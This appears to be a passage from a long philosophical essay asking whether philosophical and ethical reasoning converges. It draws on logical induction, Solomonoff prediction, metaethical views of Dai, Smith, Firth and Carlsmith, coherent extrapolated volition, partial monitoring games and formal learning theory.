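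The standard also allows slow convergence. The length of a sequence's program limits how many bad errors M makes on it, but logical inductors have no comparable limit. No program can calculate, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. If one could, we could test whether any sentence is provable by searching in parallel for a proof and for a price that falls outside some margin after the day calculated for it. An unprovable sentence has a limiting price below $1, so one of the two searches would always succeed. This would decide provability in arithmetic, which no program can do.

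By the same reasoning, no program can compute the limiting prices to a stated accuracy. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) find in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that inductive logics generally face this kind of obstacle. If the language is rich enough to express arithmetic, various natural ways of assigning probabilities to its sentences produce values that can't be defined in arithmetic. The most natural weaker requirements produce values that are definable but still uncomputable. The limiting prices of a logical inductor are also definable and uncomputable, though its daily prices are computable.

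### Sentences that nobody can settle

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent theory like PA can't prove its own consistency. But if PA is consistent, a logical inductor that learns from PA's theorems will come to treat the axioms as reliable in practice. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to the claim that no proof of up to f(n) symbols leads from the axioms to a contradiction approaches 1 as n increases.

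But the probability it assigns to the general claim "PA is consistent" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. PA's theorems never rule out worlds with extra, infinitely large "non-standard" numbers, one of which could encode a proof of a contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that the inductor, when asked about consistency in general, starts to talk about these non-standard numbers, "not unlike a human philosopher".

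A better algorithm wouldn't remove the problem. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can be coherent in the limit and also become certain of every generalisation, such as "no proof leads to a contradiction", after seeing all its instances confirmed.

If no proof determines the limiting price of such a sentence, two logical inductors may settle on different prices. Garrabrant and colleagues don't say this outright, but it follows from their theorems. Take the symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, which don't appear in the axioms. Swapping the names of some of these symbols turns any logical inductor for the axioms into another one. If no such swap ever changed a limiting price, all sequences of a given length with the same number of 1s would have the same limiting probability.

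By dominance, however, every initial segment of the alternating sequence 0101… has probability at least some fixed ε > 0. The number of sequences with equally many 0s and 1s grows with length, from 252 at ten bits to 184,756 at twenty, and eventually exceeds 1/ε. If no swap changed a limiting price, each such sequence of that length would have probability at least ε, and the total would exceed 1. So some swap changes a limiting price, and the two inductors' prices for the same sentence converge to different values.

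The argument covers only sentences about these extra symbols. Its conclusion probably also holds for PA's consistency, because the construction depends on the order of the list of traders, and traders near the top have more money to move prices.

The two inductors agree on a great deal. If the axioms prove "if φ, then ψ", both prices for that conditional converge to $1, even if one inductor settles on 20 cents for φ and the other on 70. Each can also take on φ as a new axiom. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning all of an inductor's prices on φ gives a logical inductor for the axioms plus φ. For example, if its limiting prices are 30 cents for φ and 24 cents for "φ and ψ", its probability for ψ given φ is 0.24/0.30, or 80 percent.

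Unsettled sentences are a better model for philosophy than theorems with long proofs, where waiting is enough to get the answer, because the two sides of a philosophical dispute often share no premises that settle it. Two philosophers may agree that nobody is free if every choice has a prior cause and freedom requires uncaused choices. They can still disagree forever about what freedom requires. A counterpart of logical induction would guarantee that each of them eventually reaches a stable, consistent view and never completely dismisses a consistent alternative. It wouldn't guarantee that they reach the same view or that either view is true.

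Philosophy is worse off than even this comparison suggests, because the theorem prover's list only grows, and nothing on it ever turns out to be wrong. Until 1963, a list of accepted philosophical results would have included the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. The framework has no way to withdraw an entry. Adding the opposite claim later would leave no plausible worlds, and the definition of exploitation would stop making sense. One could list only conditionals of the form "these premises imply this conclusion", which are safer, but that would leave the premises unsettled.

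### Is this what it means never to be stuck?

The 2018 forum post *My take on agent foundations* makes a stronger claim for the criterion. It uses "epistemic pit" to mean an error that a reasoner can't escape, and argues that satisfying the criterion is necessary and sufficient for not being stuck in one forever. The idea is that a permanent error leaves a pattern in the prices that some trader could exploit forever. On this reading, the algorithm matters mainly as proof that something can satisfy the criterion. The author expects the reasoning of a well-designed advanced AI to satisfy it without looking much like the algorithm.

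The claim is plausible for errors that proofs eventually expose and for lasting inconsistencies that an efficient trader could find. The theorem about ruined prices on day 23 also supports it, because a logical inductor recovers from any finite run of bad days. But the claim is too strong for sentences that proofs never settle. If a logical inductor's price for "PA is consistent" converged to 10 cents, most mathematicians would call that a permanent error, but no trader could exploit it. The criterion rules out permanent errors that an efficient critic could eventually demonstrate, and many of the errors people worry about in philosophy may not be of that kind.

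Wei Dai's reply to the post raised a different objection, to its description of such research as formalising "metaphilosophical competence". To Dai, that term means the ability to reason about how philosophy works, for instance well enough to teach it to a machine. He thought work like logical induction was itself philosophy, aimed at improving a system's rationality and general ability to form accurate beliefs. Dai argued that even if the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Garrabrant and colleagues worked, solved every open problem on its agenda, it still couldn't build an AI that was competent at philosophy.

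The author conceded that the terminology was confusing but suspected that rationality and philosophical competence aren't sharply distinct, so that enough of either brings the other. The author compared philosophy to science with very sparse and noisy data, and gave the example of logical induction, where the data were a list of things people had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. Dai found this plausible but wasn't convinced. He replied that people have different intuitions about philosophical questions, and that having good ones seems to be part of philosophical competence but doesn't obviously follow from rationality.

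The example arguably supports Dai. Garrabrant and colleagues started from 17 informal requirements, many of them decades old. They designed the criterion to meet just two, that the method be computable and that no efficient trader be able to exploit it, and proved that ten more follow. This is impressive evidence that philosophy can progress without anyone revealing a correct answer. But it was people who chose the requirements, judged which ones mattered and gave up those that couldn't be met together.

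A logical inductor does nothing comparable, because it takes its language and axioms as given. As Garrabrant and colleagues say, it "invents" theories only by brute force, running through every efficient method of detecting patterns, and it has no way to decide which questions are worth considering.

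## What would philosophical reasoning converge to?

In Solomonoff's convergence theorem, M's predictions converge to the probabilities that the true law μ fixes in advance for each bit, and M's predictions don't affect those probabilities. A logical inductor's limits are only partly independent of the inductor in this way. The axioms determine the limiting probability of every provable sentence, but if they neither prove nor disprove a sentence, its limiting probability may depend on the inductor's design.

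Philosophical reasoning might converge to truths that hold whatever anyone thinks, to what people would accept under ideal conditions, or to the view that human reflection would eventually settle on. One could also define the limit as whatever a chosen procedure ends with. There might also be no limit. These possibilities differ in how many minds would end up agreeing and in whether it makes sense to talk about a reasoner's distance from the limit.

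### How widely minds might agree

Most of the debate concerns ethics. Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* lists positions on what one should value, ranging from agreement among nearly all intelligent beings to agreement among none. Dai was unsure which is true.

| What might be the case | Who would agree | Dai's label | Corresponding limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are facts about what to value, and advanced minds tend to discover and follow them | Most intelligent beings | Realist and internalist | Truths independent of any mind |
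| There are such facts, but only part of each mind responds to them | Most intelligent beings, about moral values but not about their other values | Realist and externalist | Truths independent of any mind |
| The only facts are about how to turn drives, emotions and vague intuitions into consistent preferences | Everyone about the method, but not about the results | Relativist | What each person would accept after reflecting correctly |
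| Those facts don't exist either, but each person's reflection leads to one result | Each person's possible future selves | Subjectivist | Each person's own equilibrium |
| Reflection leads to different results depending on accidents, though there are still facts about rationality | Possibly not even one person's future selves | Moral anti-realist | None for ethics |
| There are no facts about rationality either | Nobody, even about how to make decisions | Normative anti-realist | None |

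Defining the limit by a procedure has no row of its own, because one can do it whatever the facts about value are.

### Truths independent of any mind

The closest counterpart of μ would be a set of philosophical truths that hold regardless of what anyone believes. In Dai's most optimistic scenario, species that build intergalactic civilisations tend to discover what one should value, just as they discover the right decision theory. Minds with bizarre goals, such as making as many paper clips as possible, appear occasionally but remain a minor presence.

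The error is easy to define here. If someone gives a claim a probability of 0.8, the squared error is 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false. But nobody can calculate it without knowing whether the claim is true. M isn't given the true probabilities either, but μ generates every bit that M is given, so those bits carry information about the probabilities. It's unclear what data would carry information about mind-independent truths in ethics.

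A common objection is that human minds would have no way of becoming sensitive to such truths. In the comments on Dai's list, one person wondered how evolution could "elicit" normative facts, if they exist. The reply was that it does so the same way it elicits physical facts. This reply works better for some subjects than for others. An ancestor who misjudged the width of a ravine might have died, and bad logic can be nearly as dangerous. But it is hard to see how a belief about what is ultimately valuable could have made anyone less likely to survive simply by being false.

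Even if the truths exist, reasoning may not lead to them. M converges to μ because it gives μ a positive weight, and it would not converge if it had ruled μ out from the start. Michael Smith (2024), in *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, likewise grants that one can believe in moral facts without thinking that ideal reasoners would agree about them. He thinks that moral rationalists, who hold that moral facts give every agent a reason to act, should reject this combination, since facts hidden even from ideal reasoners couldn't guide anyone.

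### What people would accept under ideal conditions

One can avoid the problem of access by defining the right answer as the one somebody would give under ideal conditions. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed such a theory, on which moral claims are about the reactions of an ideal observer. According to a summary by EPFL, this observer knows all the nonmoral facts, can imagine everything vividly, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Firth left out moral knowledge because including it would have made the definition circular.

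Firth's standard is the same for every speaker. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that this lets people genuinely disagree about ethics rather than just report different attitudes. But the theory gives a single limit only if all ideal observers would react alike, and Firth's list of traits doesn't obviously guarantee that. Two observers could know all the nonmoral facts and still differ over whether a large benefit to one person outweighs small benefits to many. Requiring the observer to be otherwise normal might reduce such differences, but then the limit depends on what is normal for humans.

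In his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, Smith claimed that people have reasons for action only if the desires of all fully rational beings would converge, and that there are grounds for expecting this. A fully rational being, in his sense, has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes making its desires coherent. The claim covers every possible rational being, so if everyone alive happened to want only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible, Smith would regard their agreement as an accident.

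Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, asks what this convergence would amount to. Perfectly rational people can surely differ over beer and wine. Smith accounts for this by treating a person's tastes as part of their circumstances, so everyone can agree that a wine lover has a reason to visit a good wine bar. Sobel thinks this may work for tastes, but not for ideals. He borrows the distinction from Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but would be willing to eat it if he came to like it. Gibbard also wants not to be cruel, and he wants this even for situations in which he would want to be cruel. For full convergence, rational beings would have to agree on which preferences are mere tastes and share all their ideals, including personal ones that people don't expect others to share, such as always dressing fashionably.

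Whether desires converge also depends on how generally we describe them. Perhaps every rational being wants to live a good life, but they surely don't all want to hear the Rolling Stones' *Exile on Main Street* at high volume. Sobel worries that a defender of convergence could answer any disagreement by describing the desires more vaguely. That would also make an error term uninformative, because almost everyone already has an error of zero if the limit is just "wanting to live a good life".

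Sobel describes a weaker kind of agreement that seems much more attainable. Fully rational beings might agree about what each person has reason to do while wanting different things themselves. For example, they could all accept that Ann has a reason to choose chocolate ice cream and Bob has a reason to choose vanilla. Even if values are relative to persons, beliefs about what each person's values imply may converge to a single limit, which an alien could in principle reach without caring about Ann or Bob.

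### Extrapolating what humanity wants

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) applies idealisation to humanity as a whole. It proposes that the initial goal of a very powerful AI should be what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had developed further together. The AI would work out what that is. In the paper's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B.

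Yudkowsky's AI is supposed to act where people's extrapolated wishes agree, leave options open where they don't, and shut down safely if humanity's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate. He doesn't assume that everyone's wishes would agree, and the proposal includes no theorem that they will. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists possible non-convergence among the proposal's main problems, and adds that Yudkowsky considered it obsolete almost immediately after publishing it.

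The essay does contain something close to an error term. Yudkowsky introduces three rough quantities, which he expected to replace with better ones:

- Spread measures how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, as when there is a 30 percent chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle measures self-contradiction, as when someone would want the banana only if they didn't get it.
- Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now.

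One can test a wish at a short distance by telling Fred where the diamond is and seeing whether he changes his mind. At a medium distance, he might need years of education first. At a long distance, he couldn't understand the wish or check whether it was really his.

Spread doesn't have to rule out a limit. Suppose that 60 percent of the ways in which a person's ideal reflection could go lead to "yes" on some question, and the rest lead to "no". If the person now gives "yes" a probability of p, the expected squared distance from the eventual answer is

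(p − 0.6)² + 0.24.

Setting p to 0.6 removes the first term, and the remaining 0.24 is due to spread. Similarly, M converges to a biased coin's probability of heads but can't predict each toss. Yudkowsky gives no such formula, and this one works only if someone can say which ways of reflecting count and how probable each is.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) doubts that anyone can identify a single correct way to idealise a person's values. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist has to decide whether their ideal self would have read it. The facts about the world don't seem to settle this. The altruist's present attitudes might, but they may conflict or be mistaken. Asking the ideal self is circular, because an altruist who reads the novel will approve of having read it, and one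 who avoids it will probably approve of having avoided it. There is also no natural place to stop idealising. If the standard is what ten copies of a person would conclude after a thousand years of thought, one can always ask why it isn't a hundred copies or a billion years.

One reply, which Carlsmith takes seriously, is to tolerate some vagueness. Hardly any plausible idealised version of a person would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so devoting one's life to this would be a mistake by almost any version of the standard. Reasoning might then converge to a range of views instead of a single view, and people could recognise large errors without being able to say which view in the range is best. Carlsmith concludes that people can't simply approximate an ideal self, because they have to decide for themselves what to become. If he is right, part of what their reasoning would converge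 to isn't settled until they make that decision.

### The equilibrium that humans would endorse

A person is in reflective equilibrium when their judgments about cases and their general principles fit together. Suppose someone believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy such a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two situations. These beliefs conflict, so the person must give up at least one. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), Carlsmith describes how philosophers work through such conflicts. They give considerable weight to intuitions about cases but will abandon some of them, and also consider how simple and appealing the principles are. He notes that philosophers can still end up endorsing different ways of harmonising their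 intuitions and principles.

Smith's 1994 argument relied on this process to produce agreement among ideal reasoners, and he now says the argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers who each reach equilibrium after carefully considering the other's premises. One ends up a utilitarian, who judges actions by the total welfare they produce, and the other a contractualist, who asks which principles people could justify to one another. To say that one of them started from bad premises, Smith would need an independent account of which premises are credible. He can't define credible premises as those that lead to the answers ideal reasoners agree on, because the argument was supposed to show that such answers exist.

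Smith's new argument starts from what an agent is. An agent forms beliefs about how to achieve its ends and acts to satisfy its desires, and Smith thinks this supplies a standard for ranking agents, as one can rank parasites by how well they live off their hosts. *The Ethics of Agency* (Smith 2025) derives two moral principles from a theory of this kind, one similar to a principle of duty and the other to a principle of promoting good outcomes. This would give all reflective agents the same moral requirements without relying on anyone's moral intuitions. However, agents have to weigh the two principles against each other, so they could still disagree unless the theory also determines the weights. The parasite example also raises a doubt about the whole approach, since something can be an excellent member of its kind without doing what it ought to do.

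In a recent essay, Carlsmith considers a more local limit, the philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. He calls this "human-like" philosophy and leaves open whether it is also correct in some absolute sense. In one of his examples, there may be no single correct way to extend existing moral practice to the question of whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People may still care that someone extends it their way, even though they can't say exactly what their way is. He finds it plausible that the right method, at least in ethics, depends on contingent features of human psychology. Teaching such a method to an AI might then be more like introducing someone to a culture than like teaching them mathematics. He suspects that the right method also depends on such features outside ethics, for instance in deciding whether to keep using a concept after science has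 changed people's picture of the world.

Dai objected in the comments that much of human philosophy must be wrong, because people disagree so much even within a single tradition. Someone who builds an AI on human-like philosophy would have to impose one tradition on everybody, have the AI reproduce the whole range of traditions, or find a compromise, and Dai finds none of these attractive. Carlsmith had partly anticipated this. He accepts that different humans might endorse different philosophies on reflection, and says that the goal would then be relative to whichever person or group the AI serves. This defines the goal, but it gives up the idea that all human reasoning has a single limit.

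For a given person and way of reflecting, the error is the difference between the person's present view and the one they would eventually reach. It has a definite value only if the reflection settles. Conflicts among the person's present judgments are easier to count, but their number is a poor estimate of the error. Smith's utilitarian and contractualist each have no conflicts left, so both would score zero even though they contradict each other. A person's judgments can also be free of conflict for years until a new case creates one.

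A more useful measure might cover only the questions that will come up. Carlsmith points out that two people with slightly different concepts of honesty, and slightly different ways of refining them, can both behave honestly wherever it matters. Errors in unusual cases may also matter less. If someone who values life meets a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation, the features that make it unclear whether the pattern is alive may also make them care less about it. Carlsmith's main exception is manipulation, where he thinks an AI with great influence over people would constantly meet unfamiliar cases in which the right answer matters enormously.

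### Whatever a procedure settles on

Sometimes the outcome of a procedure is correct just because the procedure produced it. A fair lottery, for example, has no right winner other than the ticket drawn. If philosophy were like this, one could choose a procedure, such as a thousand rounds of debate followed by a vote, and define the right answer as its result. The procedure would then converge to the right answer on every question it settled, and the questions it didn't settle would have no right answer.

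This kind of convergence doesn't need a theorem. Likewise, if we defined the "true probability" of the next bit as whatever M's forecasts tend to, M would be right in the limit whenever its forecasts settled, even if they were useless for predicting bits. Two logical inductors with different final prices for the same sentence would both be right if each were judged by its own final price. Sobel similarly points out that we could guarantee agreement among rational people by counting people as rational only if they reach certain approved conclusions, but that the guarantee would be uninteresting.

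Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a procedure that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and reads his wishes from the movement of its leaves. The procedure has a definite output, but calling it Fred's wish doesn't make it his wish. One possible remedy is for Fred to use only procedures he would endorse. Carlsmith finds this test too weak if the endorsement may come afterwards, because a procedure that brainwashed Fred could also make him approve of the brainwashing. Endorsement beforehand is a better test, but people sometimes reject a procedure they had endorsed because it leads them to abandon something they value. People who do this treat the procedure as evidence about the right answer rather than as its definition.

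The error term here is well defined wherever the procedure settles. It is the easiest of the errors to measure, and for the debate and vote one could estimate it by running smaller debates first. But a small error would show only that someone had predicted the vote well, which is all a forecaster of philosophical opinion can achieve.

### No limit at all

Reflection might also have no stable result. Dai suggests that someone's final values could depend on whether they drank a cup of coffee before they began, or on the order in which they came across philosophical arguments. Each course of reflection might still end somewhere, but nothing would make one ending more correct than another. Past disagreement doesn't show that reflection works this way, since people may differ because they have made mistakes or haven't finished thinking. Agreement wouldn't rule it out either, because people reflect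 only once and can't start again under different conditions to see whether they would reach the same result.

Two other sceptical views have different consequences for convergence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* describes error theorists, who hold that moral judgments aim at the truth but systematically miss it, and compares them to atheists. If they are right, the limit of ethical reasoning is to give a probability of 0 to every claim that something is morally wrong. A person who gives such a claim a probability of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.64. A. J. Ayer thought that "stealing money is wrong" expresses disapproval and states nothing that could be true or false. On his view, the sentence makes no claim that could have a probability, so the error is undefined.

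If philosophical reasoning has no limit, a theorem like Solomonoff's does not apply, but a regret bound still could. The predictions of a mixture of two coins can fluctuate forever while its regret relative to either coin stays at or below 1 bit. A philosophical reasoner without a limit could likewise do almost as well as its rivals, if there were a way to score them.

### Ethics, decision theory and logic

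Different branches of philosophy may converge to different kinds of answers. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai remarks that it is hard to do better in ethics than to identify morality with a huge computation particular to human minds. Rationality, as decision theorists study it, doesn't seem to depend on the details of human minds. He finds this difference puzzling because both subjects are about what one ought to do, and he doesn't claim to have explained it.

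Logic has the strongest case for a limit that all minds could share. Once the axioms and rules of inference are fixed, what follows from them doesn't depend on anyone's psychology, and every logical inductor eventually prices the theorems at $1. We can define the error for each theorem and measure it once a proof appears. But this doesn't settle whether to accept the axioms or which logic to use.

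Decision theory is less secure than Dai's contrast suggests. The last possibility on his own list is that no decision theory does better than every other in every situation, and that there is no obvious way to say which one wins overall. A commenter argued that the first part is certainly true, because for any decision theory one can imagine a world in which a powerful being destroys whoever uses it. This resembles Putnam's construction of a sequence on which a given predictor fails. The commenter suggested scoring each theory by its performance across many possible worlds, which requires a weight for each world. M also requires weights for its predictors, but the revealed outcomes gradually correct a poor choice of weights. Nothing comparable would correct the weights on possible worlds, because an agent sees the results of its decisions in only one of them.

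## Why does it matter that philosophy never reveals its answers?

People who say that philosophy has no ground truth may mean that no facts fix the right answers, that nobody ever sees the right answers, or that there is no agreed way to grade an answer. In the prediction game, these correspond to having no true law, no revealed outcomes and no scoring rule. They weaken M's guarantees to very different degrees.

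M's regret bound holds on every sequence, so it doesn't depend on there being a true law. Doubts about whether ethics has mind-independent truths therefore don't rule out a guarantee of that kind.

M can't learn without revealed outcomes. In Sterkenburg's presentation, as in any Bayesian mixture, the predictors' weights change only in response to revealed bits. If the bits stopped appearing, M could keep making forecasts, but it would use the same weights for all of them.

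Even if every answer were revealed, "the best method" would have no definite meaning until people agreed on a scoring rule. Suppose someone reveals the answers to 100 questions. Anna gave the right answer a probability of 0.99 on 98 of them and 0.01 on the other two. Ben gave it 0.9 every time. Anna did better by log loss, with a total of 14.7 bits to Ben's 15.2, but Ben did better by squared error, with a total of 1 to Anna's 1.97 or so. Hutter therefore requires the predictor to know the loss function in advance.

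### Odds that never change

Suppose two hypotheses start with odds of 4 to 1, which is what M's weights would give them if one program were two bits shorter than the other. Both assign a probability of 0.7 to the first observation. Bayes's rule multiplies both weights by 0.7, so the odds are still 4 to 1. If the hypotheses also assign equal probabilities to every later observation, the odds will still be 4 to 1 after a million observations.

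Now take two hypotheses that disagree. One gives 0.9 to each thing that happens and the other gives 0.6. Each observation multiplies the odds between them by 1.5, and ten observations multiply them by about 58. Even if the worse predictor started with four times the weight, the better one would overtake it at the fourth observation and lead by about 14 to 1 after the tenth. (That is a lucky run. If the better predictor's probabilities are the true ones, about one observation in ten will go against it, and the typical factor after ten is nearer 10 than 58.)

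Bayesians often say that the prior washes out, meaning that people with different starting weights come to agree as evidence accumulates. The example shows that this happens only where the hypotheses assign different probabilities to the evidence, however much of it there is.

Presentists, for instance, hold that only the present exists, and eternalists hold that past and future things do too. If both views give the same probability to every observation, including every clock reading and every memory, no amount of evidence will change the odds between them. A philosopher who starts at 4 to 1 for presentism and one who starts at 4 to 1 against it will never get any closer, even if both update correctly.

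M has this limitation even when it receives every bit, because the convergence theorems are about its forecasts. Two programs could print the same sequence while one of them also simulates a conscious observer who never affects the output. The programs make identical predictions, so M's regret relative to one always equals its regret relative to the other. M may come to forecast the sequence perfectly without the data shifting the odds between the program with an observer and the one without. The halting box from the aliens' story raised a similar problem, since M could forecast the box's verdicts and still be wrong about what the box was. Revealed outcomes are necessary for learning which hypothesis is true, but not sufficient.

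### Games in which the loss stays hidden

Computer scientists use partial monitoring games to study the many cases between seeing every outcome and seeing none. In each round, a learner chooses an action and the environment chooses an outcome. The learner knows from the start two tables that list the loss and the feedback for every combination of action and outcome. After each round, it sees the feedback but not the loss. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best single action in hindsight.

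*Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) sorted nearly all games with finitely many actions and outcomes into four classes (trivial, easy, hard and hopeless), according to how fast the best possible learner's regret grows in the worst case. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) classified the remaining games and corrected some errors in the earlier proofs.

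The smallest hopeless game has two actions and two outcomes. Read as a quiz, it looks like this:

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "true" | Loss 0, feedback "thank you" | Loss 1, feedback "thank you" |
| Answer "false" | Loss 1, feedback "thank you" | Loss 0, feedback "thank you" |

Suppose the learner answers "true" in k of the n rounds on average. The feedback is always the same, so k can't depend on which claims are true. The learner's regret is n − k if all the claims are true, since always answering "true" would have produced no errors, and k if all of them are false. These add up to n, so at least one of them is n/2 or more. After a million rounds, the learner may have made 500,000 more errors than one that gives the same answer every time.

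One informative action is enough to change this. Lattimore and Szepesvári describe a simplified spam filter that labels each message "spam" or "not spam", loses 1 for a wrong label and learns nothing from labelling. It may also answer "don't know", which costs a fixed amount c and reveals what the message was. Depending on c, and on whether this third answer exists, the same problem falls into any of the four classes:

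| The "don't know" answer | Class | Growth of regret over n rounds | Rough size at a million rounds, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Trivial | 0 | 0 |
| Costs up to 1/2 | Easy | √n | 1,000 |
| Costs more than 1/2 | Hard | n^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Doesn't exist | Hopeless | n | 1,000,000 |

The power of 2/3 comes from a trade-off. If checking a message adds a loss of more than 1/2, tossing a coin loses less on average, so the filter should check only in order to learn. Checking m messages adds a loss proportional to m. It leaves an error of about 1/√m in the estimated share of spam, which can add a loss of about n/√m over n rounds. The total loss is smallest when m is around n^(2/3). The regret per message then still goes to 0, even though the filter leaves most messages unchecked.

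A learner can also succeed without ever seeing an outcome in full. Bartók and colleagues give the example of a seller who sets a price for each customer and finds out only whether the customer buys. If the customer doesn't buy, the seller loses a fixed amount, say $4. If the customer does buy, the loss is the difference between the price and the most the customer would have paid, which the seller never learns. Suppose prices are in whole dollars, and 60 percent of customers buy at $10 and 50 percent at $11. Raising the price to $11 loses the sale to 10 percent of all customers, which costs an average of 40 cents per customer. It also brings in an extra dollar from the 50 percent who still buy, an average gain of 50 cents. So $11 is better by 10 cents per customer, and the seller can work this out from the sales alone.

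The seller's game meets a condition called global observability, meaning that the feedback from all the actions together is enough to estimate the difference in loss between any two actions. In games that don't meet this condition, regret grows in proportion to time.

Even detailed feedback can fail to meet the condition. Another of Bartók and colleagues' games has six outcomes. The first action gives a loss of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, depending on the outcome, and the second gives a loss of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 or 1. The feedback identifies each of the first four outcomes but is the same for the fifth and sixth. Suppose that in every nine rounds the first outcome occurs four times and the ambiguous signal appears five times. If the fifth outcome produced the signal each time, the first action's total loss over the nine rounds is 29 and the second's is 34. If the sixth outcome produced it, the totals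 are reversed. The feedback shows that the second action is better whenever the signal appears, but not by how much, so the learner can't tell which action is better overall.

Ethics seems to contain many problems of this kind. People may agree that a farming practice benefits humans and harms animals, and that the harm matters morally. But if nothing ever shows how much it matters, they may still be unable to tell whether the practice is right.

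It may seem unfair to measure a learner against an action it had no way of identifying. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) mentions another definition of regret, which in hopeless games compares the learner with a standard it can reach. In the quiz, nobody can guarantee an average loss below 1/2, so a learner who always tosses a coin has no regret by that standard. This is a reasonable way to judge the learner, but the coin-tosser still knows nothing about the claims.

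### Questions that no data settle

In formal learning theory, by contrast, a method succeeds if it eventually settles on the right answer, however long that takes and however much loss it incurs on the way. The field grew out of work in the 1960s by Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold. Dai's comparison with General Turing Machines suggested this standard for philosophy.

The philosopher Kevin Kelly developed the theory in a 1996 book. In a later chapter, *Naturalism Logicized*, he calls a hypothesis globally underdetermined if the same infinite stream of data could arise whether the hypothesis is true or false. No method can then find its truth value in every case. A method's conjectures depend only on the data, so on that stream it makes the same conjectures whether the hypothesis is true or false, and any answer it settles on is wrong in one of those cases. Neither unlimited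 computing power nor unlimited revisions would help.

This is much worse than having every finite body of data leave the question open, though the two are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) gives an example of the milder situation. Suppose that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. No number of black swans refutes the first hypothesis, because they could all be exceptions. Yet a method is certain to end up right if it starts with either hypothesis and switches whenever more than 70 percent of the swans seen so far have the other colour. Since the exceptions run out, their share eventually falls below 30 percent and stays there. Nothing signals that the method has reached the truth, or in William James's phrase, "no bell tolls".

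Nobody has ever decisively refuted materialism or dualism, but that does not by itself put the dispute beyond reach. Whether it is beyond reach depends on whether an endless inquiry would go differently if one of them were true.

Even that isn't always enough. One of Kelly's examples is the hypothesis that some Turing machine generates a given sequence. A method can settle on "yes" whenever this hypothesis is true, but no such method also settles on "no" whenever it is false. *Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) finds a similar limit in statistics. Given endless random observations, a computable method can learn some properties of their mean with only finitely many errors, but not others, even if it may revise its answer forever.

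Learning theorists sometimes avoid underdetermination by requiring a theory to fit every observation rather than to be true. If the only non-black ravens stay hidden forever, "all ravens are black" is false but fits every observation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts a method that settles on it as successful. This weaker standard is sensible for ornithology, but it concedes a lot in philosophy, where the dispute is often about facts that are never observed.

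The same article describes two other ways out, using a case from psychology. In 1994 Clark Glymour asked whether experiments on normal and brain-damaged people could reveal which modules make up a mind and how they connect. He argued that no amount of evidence about stimuli and responses could distinguish some possible architectures from each other. He also explored what richer kinds of evidence would add, such as one patient who understands speech but not writing and another who understands writing but not speech. Jeffrey Bub replied that complete observations of behaviour would reveal the structure of a normal mind, under certain restrictive assumptions about how modules connect.

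Philosophers can copy both moves, but Bub's is less useful to them. For example, someone could use behaviour to settle whether a machine is conscious by assuming that anything that behaves like a conscious being is one. But most people who disagree about the machine also disagree about that assumption.

### Answers that come late

An answer that takes a century to arrive is very different from one that never arrives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* makes a corresponding distinction between theories we can't tell apart with present evidence and theories we couldn't tell apart even with all possible evidence.

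In his 2001 paper, Hutter discusses two relaxed versions of the prediction game that are relevant here. In partial prediction, the predictor forecasts only some symbols, such as every tenth, and its loss on the others counts as zero. His general loss bound covers this case, but the predictor still sees every symbol, so it gets as much feedback as before. In delayed prediction, each symbol becomes known only after a fixed number of rounds. Hutter mentions this as a possible extension but proves nothing about it.

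For a fixed pool of methods, a simple construction handles delayed answers. When answers arrive immediately, an equal mixture of ten methods has a regret of at most about 3.3 bits relative to each of them. If each answer arrives only after nine further forecasts, one can run ten separate copies of the mixture and assign the questions to them in rotation. Each copy then receives the answer to its previous question before its next turn. Its regret is therefore still at most about 3.3 bits, so the total is at most about 33 bits, which is negligible over 10,000 questions.

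A fixed delay therefore multiplies the limit on regret but leaves it finite, though the guarantee can take a long time to become useful. With one question a year and a century's wait for each answer, one needs 100 copies, and the limit is about 332 bits. Guessing fifty-fifty loses one bit a year, so the guarantee is no better than guessing for the first 332 years. If the answers never come, no number of copies is enough.

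### Does philosophy fit these results?

None of these theorems is about philosophy. Applying them to philosophy is an inference, and it assumes that philosophical questions produce no feedback that distinguishes between the possible answers. That assumption is false for some questions.

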